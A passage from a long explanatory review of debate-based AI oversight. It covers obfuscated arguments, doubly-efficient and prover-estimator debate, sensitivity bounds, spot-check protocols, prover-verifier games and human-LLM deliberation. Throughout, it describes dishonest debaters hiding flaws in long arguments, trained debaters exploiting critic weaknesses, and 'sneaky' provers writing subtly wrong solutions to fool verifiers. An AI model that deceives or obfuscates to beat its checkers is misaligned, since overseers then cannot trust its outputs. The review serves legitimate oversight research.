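Barnes and Christiano did not expect this lie to work, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. A critic's failure to find a mistake would then count for more in an argument about testing for primes than in one about factoring. They saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments. A commenter suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that an expert's suspicion might come from having solved many physics problems and learned to sense which approaches become messy. That sense may be reliable, but it is hard to defend step by step.

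According to Barnes and Christiano, the judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw. This is possible if the argument is small, or if it remains correct unless many of its steps are wrong. If the 200-step argument failed only when at least 20 steps were wrong, checking 20 steps at random would find an error about 89% of the time. Later theoretical work builds on the second property, called "stability".

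With unlimited computing power, debaters could settle every problem in PSPACE, and cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano's conclusion is much weaker than this early theory seemed to promise. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they conclude, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA. For these problems, a prover can write out a complete proof of manageable length, and a checker can verify it quickly with the help of some random choices. But if the debaters can write out the whole proof, a model trained to imitate the judge could read it all without a debate.

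### How often should this happen?

The physics debates show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often honest debaters would lose to them. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could construct one for every physics question they were studying, and supported this with examples rather than win rates. When a commenter asked whether they had tested the arguments on other experts, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. Experts new to the arguments might have found some of the flaws.

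Mathematical proofs have the fragile structure that the tactic exploits, since one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Barnes and Christiano point out that some incorrect proofs were believed for years. But mathematicians often have good ways to locate an error. A critic who knows a counterexample to the theorem can follow it through the proof and look for the first line that is false in that case. In a 2025 comment, Barnes said that suitable mathematical concepts can also let debaters tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, and so which branch to dispute. The critic's task is harder when the theorem is true but the proof has a gap, because no counterexample exists, or when the critic has only an indirect reason to think the theorem false.

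Practical decisions are often hard to debate because the relevant knowledge comes from experience, not explicit reasoning. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check. They think experts can reasonably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could justify to a layperson, at that level of confidence, in a reasonable time. In an example Barnes credits to Christiano, a model that learns to translate without seeing any paired translations might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its translation that a person could follow.

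Decisions have one advantage over proofs, since a conclusion backed by several independent pieces of evidence may survive an error in one of them. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence. Software often lacks this advantage. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who submits a change with all the logic in one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

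In all these cases, the debaters are about equally capable. In a comment under the same post, Irving said that a much stronger model may use arguments that it can follow but its opponent cannot answer. The honest debater could then lose even though the dishonest one can identify the exact flaw.

### Evidence from language models

By 2025, researchers planning to rely on debate still considered the problem unsolved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe to deploy. It identifies obfuscated arguments as the main reason debate could fail to reach the answer that a full examination of the argument would give. In his 2026 interview, Irving said there was still no good solution and that any method of scalable oversight could run into the problem once AI systems surpass their supervisors.

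Experiments with language models have provided little evidence either way. Irving wrote in 2025 that the follow-up experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so few researchers had studied it in detail. The choice of tasks is one likely reason for the lack of evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that early experiments concentrated on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The debaters can read the passage, while the judge sees only short verified quotations from it. An honest debater can often expose a false answer by quoting the right sentence, so an error that neither debater can find is unlikely.

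In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) came closer to a test by training language models on prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which the critic assigns probabilities to the sub-claims instead of having to locate the flaw. The two debaters began as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, very small by current standards, and larger models checked the final claims. Training did not produce truthful or robust reasoning. The debaters exploited weaknesses in the critic's estimates or settled into uninformative play.

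Guan and Hou argue that the cause is how such models learn, not merely their size. A single experiment with such small models only weakly supports that claim, and it is even weaker evidence about obfuscated arguments. The questions came from QuALITY, and the debaters could not keep up a useful exchange, so the experiment does not show whether more capable debaters would hide flaws in complicated arguments. Much larger models may also be too weak for a fair test. Irving said in 2026 that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points over several hours.

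A better experiment would need harder questions and more demanding standards. Barnes favours well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and would ask whether they reach the right answer very reliably. An experiment designed only to show a statistically significant gain needs many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap and shallow ones. Irving said his group hoped to run more experiments with people and to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments.

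Jacob Pfau, another participant in the 2025 discussion, suggested a dataset to test how often debaters can find arguments that survive a few errors. They would debate whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only they would see the textbook's proof. A liar could offer a different proof that was also correct, so checking the steps would not show which proof was in the textbook. The debaters would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

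## Under what rules does honesty provably win?

Theorists have looked for rules under which the honest side wins with a realistic amount of work, so that liars can't win with arguments whose flaws nobody can find. They published three main protocols between 2023 and 2026, and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind worked on all of them. The first, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the entire argument. The two later protocols let them skip most of it, but an honest debater can then rely only on arguments that still hold despite small errors.

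All three protocols model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to a question without revealing how it reached the answer. The judge's queries to the oracle represent asking a person, which is expensive, while a debater's queries represent the debater's own prediction of what a person would say. Some famous theorems about interactive proofs don't apply in this model because they require the verifier's procedure as explicit code, which nobody has for human judgment.

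### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, starts from tasks like drafting a long contract. One misplaced comma can cost millions, but nobody has time to read every clause of every contract a model writes in training. The protocol assumes that a person with enough time could check the work by following a procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgment. The debate then has three moves:

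1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob reads the record and either accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, reading only the few earlier entries it depends on.

Bob can always find a flaw, because Alice has written out every step and he can redo each one. If each question to the oracle is l bits long, the theorem gives these costs:

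- each honest debater works for O(T log T) time;
- the judge works for O(l log T) time;
- the judge asks O(1) questions of the oracle.

The notation O(f) means "at most some constant multiple of f", so O(1) means at most a fixed number, however long the procedure is. The honest side always wins, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need to do only modest work.

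This version assumes that a question of judgment has one fixed answer. In a second version, people may disagree, and at each step Alice states how likely a person is to say yes. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because it has a clear methodological flaw, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, human raters consider the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

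Small errors in such estimates can add up over many steps, so the protocol works well only for procedures that don't amplify them much. A procedure is "K-Lipschitz" if changing every answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. For such a procedure, the judge needs O(K²) questions. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so a majority vote over about 65 debates would make the verdict about 95% reliable.

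K can be as large as the number of steps, T. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 separate judgments all come out "yes". Lowering the chance of each "yes" from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance of the conclusion to 37%, and K is close to 1,000. Since the judge's work grows with K², checking all 1,000 judgments would take less work. The protocol saves work only when K is well below the square root of T.

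Even a fixed number of questions can be large. For K = 1, the judge in the published protocol uses about 20 million samples to estimate the share of people who say yes to within 1/600. The proof is about how the required resources grow, not about practical constants, and a version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants.

The protocol also handles tasks where Alice has to find the solution herself. She announces the solution with a justification, and the debate goes through the steps a person would take to check both. This covers any problem whose solutions people could verify by long and careful thought. Her opponent and the judge also see the solution, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out, which may matter if it is a trade secret. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters who argue honestly may still disclose information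 they shouldn't.

After training, the developer would keep running the debates, but without human judges. Alice's output would stand unless Bob pointed out a flaw. A user would depend entirely on Bob's ability to find errors and willingness to report them.

The main limitation is that somebody has to write the whole argument. A programmer would have to explain every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. A conclusion that rests on a million small judgments needs a million entries, even though the judge looks at only one. The debaters also have to predict human judgments very accurately.

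### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol for cases like the code reviewer's, where a critic suspects an error but cannot locate it. Alice, the prover, splits up the claim as before, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that depends on how well the two agree.
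2. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. A program uses these probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each one, then works out what the results imply for the claim.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
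5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues on it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

If Bob gave the claim probability p and the result is m (1 for true, 0 for false), Alice receives a(m − p) times the stake for that round. Here a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the negative of that amount.

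Under the older rules, a liar won 99.5% of the time with the earlier 200-step argument containing one hidden error. Under the new rules, Bob can give every step a 99.5% chance of being right. If Alice sends a random step to the judge and says Bob's number is too low, she gains 0.005 in 199 cases out of 200 and loses 0.995 in the other, so her average gain is zero. It can be positive only if she knows something about the error's location that Bob's estimates leave out.

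The stakes rise each round to protect an honest Alice. A dishonest Bob can give false but consistent estimates for several rounds, and Alice may lose money in all of them. Eventually he must either contradict himself or have his estimate checked against the judge's answer, and by then the stake is large enough to repay all her losses.

The two guarantees, for questions n bits long, are:

- Completeness: if Alice answers honestly, can answer every sub-claim and has a suitable argument, she earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average, whatever Bob does.
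- Soundness: for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob, not vastly more complex than she is, who keeps her average earnings to at most P/n + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly.

The numbers ε and η are small margins of error. An Alice who is right 70% of the time can earn roughly 0.7/n, compared with almost 1/n for one who is always right. For a 1,000-bit question, the difference is 0.0003 per debate. The designers estimate that training would need on the order of n debates to get a useful signal, far fewer than a random search for a single flaw would need.

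### What the prover-estimator guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds only on average, so it suits training better than checking a single proof. When training succeeds, Alice correctly answers a fraction greater than 1 − 4ε of questions, which is over 96% if ε is 0.01.

The guarantee also depends on which player adapts to the other. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Here Alice commits first, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

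The proof shows that a fairly simple strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find it. The construction starts with uninformative estimates. Each step finds a test, built from Alice's own abilities, that can distinguish the estimates from the truth, then adjusts the estimates until that test fails. Only a limited number of corrections are possible, which keeps Bob fairly simple. But each correction uses the true answers, which the debate is meant to find, so in practice training has to produce Bob's strategy some other way.

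Calling Bob "fairly simple" also assumes that Alice splits each claim into only a few parts. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a million for 10 sub-claims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99. The bound is an upper limit from one proof, so Bob may need less, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee when Alice splits a claim into many parts.

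The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities don't change the conclusion's probability much. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if shifting every sub-claim's probability by less than ε always shifts the conclusion's probability by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so errors must at least halve between the sub-claims and the conclusion.

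Without stability, a dishonest Bob could hide a large error among many small ones. Suppose a true claim follows from ten true sub-claims that must all hold. If Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance, he implies only a 35% chance that the claim is true. He is off by 65 points on the claim, but at the next level Alice cannot challenge him on an error of more than ten points. Scientists who combine many studies often test for the same weakness by dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

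An honest Alice may lose if her argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice win. At worst, instability makes the method reject good arguments, so Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety.

The designers also show how Alice can make an unstable argument stable by backing each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and going with the majority. Small doubts about each piece then hardly affect the result. However, the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. Five studies that all used the same faulty survey would all give the same wrong answer. If Alice relies on voting, safety also depends on independence, which the judge has to assess somehow.

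Barnes, who had led the physics debates, was impressed by the technical work when Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, but she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims. Her view seems fair, because although the protocol stops a liar from benefiting from an argument nobody can check, an honest debater still needs a stable argument, and the theorem does not establish how often one exists.

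### The fractional block sensitivity protocol

Li and colleagues published a protocol in October 2026 that gives stronger guarantees with simpler moves. In their example, an AI research agent, Alice, claims that a statistical assumption in her paper is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published papers in the area are correct and support it. Alice labels each paper as supporting the claim or not, and says that 66 of them (two thirds) do.

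If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 labels are wrong. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false label by picking one of the 66 at random.

His chances depend on the size of the majority that Alice claims:

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest false labels if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
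|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

If a single paper is also too much for the judge to assess, Alice splits the claim about that paper into 99 smaller claims, and splits each of those again. Three levels of splitting produce 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. In each run of the debate, Bob picks one branch at random at every level, and the judge rules on the one claim Bob reaches. If Alice says that at every level two thirds of the sub-claims hold, a false original claim leads to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64.

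A single win is therefore only weak evidence for Alice's claim, but a single loss is enough to reject it, because an honest Alice never loses. The chance that a false claim survives N runs is at most (63/64)^N, which falls below 5% after about 190 runs, so the judge would make about 190 judgments instead of 970,299.

This calculation holds only if the judge is very reliable. If the judge wrongly rejected one true claim in 100 at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 190 runs about 85% of the time. A dishonest Bob could do more damage by steering the debate towards claims that the judge gets wrong.

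Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her. One false label would overturn the result, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time. Over three levels, the chance falls to 1 in 125,000 per run, so 95% detection would take about 374,000 runs. Under the rules, Bob can avoid this work by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately.

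Alice loses even if exactly 50 papers support the claim. She can't safely give the opposite answer either, because she would have to mislabel papers and Bob could catch her. A close question therefore stays unsettled unless Alice finds another way to argue it. Li and colleagues find this reasonable for matters of judgment, where people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every piece of evidence.

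### How the sensitivity measure works

The protocol has to measure the sensitivity of any argument, not only of a majority vote. Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, which they treat as equivalent to stability. They call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. If Alice claims a majority with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, but if she claims only 50, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself.

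Bob gives every sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. Among all the weightings that do this, he looks for the one with the smallest total. That smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block

For 66 papers, he gives each a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 4. For 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50.

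Bob then picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1. If the total weight is at most ρ, Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels of splitting, this gives the theorem:

P(Alice loses) ≥ ρ^(−d) whenever her original answer is wrong

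An honest Alice always wins if she can split the claim so that the sensitivity never exceeds ρ and she can answer every sub-claim she lists. Bob needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, but doesn't have to know which of them are true.

The guarantee applies to each question. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but their paper contains no training experiments.

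They also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the judge and an honest Bob together put m questions to the oracle. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ, whether the claim is true or false, they need

m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρ^d

In the 99-paper example, 95% reliability requires more than 50 judgments under any rules and about 190 under theirs. The lower bound holds even if Bob and the judge can see the whole tree of sub-claims, but it assumes that every claim at the bottom is a different question and that human judgment is a black box. A better protocol would have to use knowledge of how people judge, or perhaps Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

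### What stability means for a deductive proof

Most mathematical proofs fail the stability test. A theorem that rests on ten lemmas needs all ten, so each lemma is a sensitive block by itself and the sensitivity is 10. Repeatedly halving the proof, as in the earlier 1,024-step example, doesn't help because each split has a sensitivity of 2, and over ten levels these multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If one step is wrong and Bob chooses halves at random, he reaches it with probability 1/1,024. He would need about 3,070 runs for a 95% chance of finding it, which is three times the work of reading the proof. According to the lower bound, Bob and the judge together need at least 922 judgments under any rules that treat human judgment as a black box.

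Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit because Bob reads the whole proof. If Alice writes out all 1,024 steps, he can check each one and send the judge only the bad one. For an informal proof of manageable length, this is the most useful of the three protocols, provided Bob accurately predicts which steps a careful mathematician would reject. The later protocols would be most valuable for arguments too long to write out, but they handle long chains of deductions worst.

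The lower bound also assumes that knowing the answer to one claim at the bottom reveals nothing about the others. In mathematics these claims are often closely related, which is why a counterexample can lead a critic directly to the false step. No current theorem establishes how often critics have such a shortcut.

Extra evidence solves only part of the problem. Alice might support each lemma with a second proof, a numerical test and some known special cases, so that an honest argument no longer depends on one uncertain judgment per lemma. But the theorem still depends on every lemma. If there are ten lemmas and each is decided by a majority of nine checks, five wrong answers are enough to make a false lemma pass. A check chosen at random from the 90 would have only a 1 in 18 chance of being one of those five.

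Practical decisions are often less fragile than proofs because they can rest on several kinds of evidence. But a single error can still make a decision wrong, such as missing that a patient is allergic to the recommended drug.

### How many judgments does debate need?

The earlier count of the bits a judge has to read seems to give a far more hopeful answer. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the smallest number that is enough for a correct verdict the debate query complexity. They prove that the problems debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which this number grows no faster than a multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question. In symbols,

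PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

where DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of problem f. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with one addition, a limited amount of advice that may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

The proof applies the earlier method for circuits to the judge's reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to weigh the transcript, and Bob points to any wrong step. If that reasoning takes m elementary steps, the judge has to read only about log₂ m + 3 bits.

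The number of queries needed grows very slowly with the length of the computation. For a million-bit question whose answer depends on every bit, the minimum is roughly 20. If the computation has as many steps as the square of the question's length, the formula from Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 43. Their conclusion that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, is therefore too optimistic as a general figure.

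The much larger numbers in the paper by Li and colleagues don't contradict this result. The log n theorem assumes that Bob can find any wrong step, however much computation that takes, while Li and colleagues count the judgments he needs to find it. A human judge's reading time is therefore unlikely to limit debate, because most of the work is in finding the right thing for the judge to read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would be enough if the debaters had limited power, or if the judge were something whose workings they don't know, such as a large language model. They also note that it would be very hard to prove that debate needs many more queries. A proof that some problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 queries would show that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n.

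### Can debaters learn to play the honest strategy?

The theorems show that honest strategies win, but not that training will find them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out the central problem. Earlier theory assumes debaters already know how the judge will respond, whereas real models must learn this from verdicts. They also doubt that computing power will be AI systems' main advantage over people. Even a very capable AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. It is more likely to know facts about the world that people don't.

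In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer answers each question, debates the answer with a Responder, and sees the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. The researchers count the wrong answers the Proposer gives while learning.

They first show that minimising worst-case losses can be a poor goal. A Responder must lose whenever the Proposer gives a true answer with an irrefutable argument. In the worst case, that happens in every round, so every Responder strategy, including one that never resists, has the same worst-case loss and counts as optimal.

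In one constructed example, the judge recognises one good argument and otherwise believes whatever the Responder says. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, a wrong answer can win every round, and the Proposer has no incentive to change it. This happens a quarter of the time, so at least a quarter of all answers are wrong on average. If the Responder always disagrees, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

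Lechner and colleagues propose that debaters minimise regret instead, which for the Responder means counting only the losses it could have avoided. The total number of wrong answers cannot exceed the two debaters' combined regret. The example is mainly a warning about worst-case analysis. An ordinary training algorithm would penalise a Responder for agreeing with a wrong answer and losing, and would probably teach it to stop agreeing with wrong answers.

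The next result challenges the adversarial format. For one set of possible judges, opponents who minimise regret can get half of all questions wrong, but debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Cooperative debaters choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides, even if one side loses the exchange. The paper defines a number, the debate learning dimension d, that equals the fewest mistakes cooperative debaters can guarantee without randomising. These constructed cases don't show how often competition would hinder learning in practice. Cooperation also requires both models to want the right answer, which a developer who doesn't trust them can't assume.

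Wrong verdicts do more harm here than in ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each guess. There, if k of those answers are wrong, a good learner makes about k extra mistakes, plus a term that becomes small relative to k as k grows. For debate, Lechner and colleagues constructed problems where k wrong verdicts cause at least a constant multiple of kd mistakes, whatever the learner does. They also found a randomised method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, so the worst case grows no faster than kd. If d is large, even a judge who is only occasionally wrong may train a debater that often makes mistakes.

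## Can a judge manage without two opposed debaters?

Debate needs a second AI system that argues against the first. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that this may be too much to require, because the two systems must have equal abilities and proper incentives to oppose each other, and one of them must be truthful.

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can beat a far stronger opponent. Debate doesn't assume that a system is truthful, but it relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute. The second system must also make a real effort to find flaws. If a developer trains two copies of one model and neither exposes the other's mistakes, the judge learns nothing.

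### One prover and random checks

A theorem from 1992 shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class that debate covers, but the theorem doesn't extend to human judgment. Adding a second prover who disagrees solves this problem, which is one reason theorists turned to debate.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that one prover is not enough in general. If a result depends on every one of many unpredictable judgments, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues looked for cases where one prover is enough.

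The first favourable case is a robust procedure. A procedure is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgments in it change. A false result then requires many wrong judgments, and the verifier can find one by spot-checking. The cheapest version works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the procedure and records every question of judgment with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot alter an entry later.
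3. It proves, again by cryptography, that it has a record which matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, the prover reveals them, and a person answers those questions afresh.

Suppose ε is 5%. If the claimed result is false, more than 5% of the recorded judgments must be wrong, and 59 random checks will find at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the record has a thousand entries or a million. This version is secure only against a prover that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it needs more checks when later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

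Robustness closely resembles the stability that the later debate protocols require. In the example of the 99 papers, Bob picks papers at random, which a judge could do without him. An opponent is most useful when errors are rare and somebody has to search for them.

*How to Avoid Debate* opens with the example of a long legal contract, which fails the robustness condition because every passage has to be right. If one clause in 1,000 is bad, 59 random checks will find it only about 6% of the time, whereas an opponent who has read the whole contract can point to it. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. That guards against a careless reader, but the contract, like an informal proof, still depends on every part being right.

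In the second favourable case, the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula in which the variables appear only to small powers. This case doesn't need robustness. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a random point will almost always show that they differ. Low-degree polynomials behave similarly. The prover encodes its questions and answers as polynomials, and the verifier compares them with the true formula at one random point, which takes a single query.

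Any database can be converted into this form, so the method could help check work that relies on a large fixed dataset. Somebody would still have to compute the true value at the random point, which usually doesn't correspond to any entry in the database. There is no reason to expect human judgments to follow such a formula, and a person could not answer a "question" that is only a point between real questions, so robustness is the relevant condition for matters of judgment.

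### Training a model to be easy to check

Spot checks are useful only if a person can judge the entries they pick. Prover-verifier games address this by training a model to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Anil and colleagues proposed them in 2021 and tried them in toy settings. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues then tested the idea at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems, with models from the GPT-4 family (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

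One model, the prover, played two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers used the known answers to train a much smaller verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover against this verifier and added the prover's new solutions, including wrong ones that had convinced the verifier, to the training data for the next verifier.

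The lies became subtler over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution's only error is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875. It so rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

Kirchner and colleagues tested how easily people could check the solutions by giving 75 people 45 seconds for each one. They compared the results with those for solutions from a model trained only to reach the right answer. That model's solutions grew longer during training and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answers were right. People judged them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions.

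After several rounds against the verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

People also seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments. Training also became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, measured by training computation, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

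Unlike a debate judge, the reader of a finished solution gets no help from an opponent. The sneaky prover takes part only in training, where the verifier learns to recognize misleading solutions from its examples. Training also needs problems with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for a new theorem or a difficult medical decision, so a developer would have to hope that a model trained on easier problems still writes checkable arguments for these harder ones.

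Later work has tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to solve problems and a second, called a translator, to turn the solutions into an easily checked form, so the solver never has to trade accuracy for clarity. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar, partly because they worried that pressure on a model's working notes might teach it to hide its intentions. Amit and colleagues instead proposed "self-proving models", which prove each answer to a fixed verifier. As Chen and colleagues point out, that work covers computations for which interactive proofs already exist, so it doesn't extend to human judgment.

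### Conversation as an interactive proof

People already question a language model about its answers before deciding whether to believe it, but a fluent model can talk them into a false conclusion. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) propose in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the person may ask for explanations and follow up suspicions, but should count only passed checks towards acceptance, however persuasive the model's answers are.

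One example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser lists all the requirements the schedule must meet, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap", and checks randomly chosen ones against fixed records. If the organiser picks the requirement about Lee and compares the times correctly, the schedule fails regardless of the model's claims.

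Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth. The first, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes in practice:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. If a check catches a false claim half the time and the person never makes a mistake in carrying it out, each pass doubles the evidence. With δ at 5%, the threshold is 20, so five passes are enough.

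Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim is accepted with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. The guarantee for true claims is weaker, because each additional check is another chance for the model to answer badly or the person to make a mistake. If each check goes well with probability 0.99, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is about 95% after five checks but only 37% after 100.

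Splitting the work into small checks can still be worthwhile. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. A person could check this by doing the whole multiplication or by using a shortcut called Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. The shortcut takes far less arithmetic, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues set a target of at most 5% false acceptance. They calculate that five such checks limit it to 3.3%, while one attempt at the full multiplication limits it only to 6.2%, because the person may make a mistake. These figures depend on how tiring each task is assumed to be, and if the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets the target.

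The method can be less efficient than checking the whole schedule. If there are 100 requirements and one conflict, and the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, the method requires over 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of missing the conflict to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time.

The theory also needs values for q and c that hold whatever the model does. For a list of requirements, the random draw determines q. Nobody has measured c for people reviewing a model's arguments, and a model might lower it by presenting accurate evidence in a confusing way. Zhang and colleagues cite a discouraging 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result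 was unreliable. The framework also excludes contested judgments, which have no agreed truth to check against.

The only experiments so far used a second language model in place of the person, and that model did not run the prescribed checks or apply the threshold rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku rejected it in over 90% of cases. The advantage disappeared on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, where Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones.

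### Experts who try to agree

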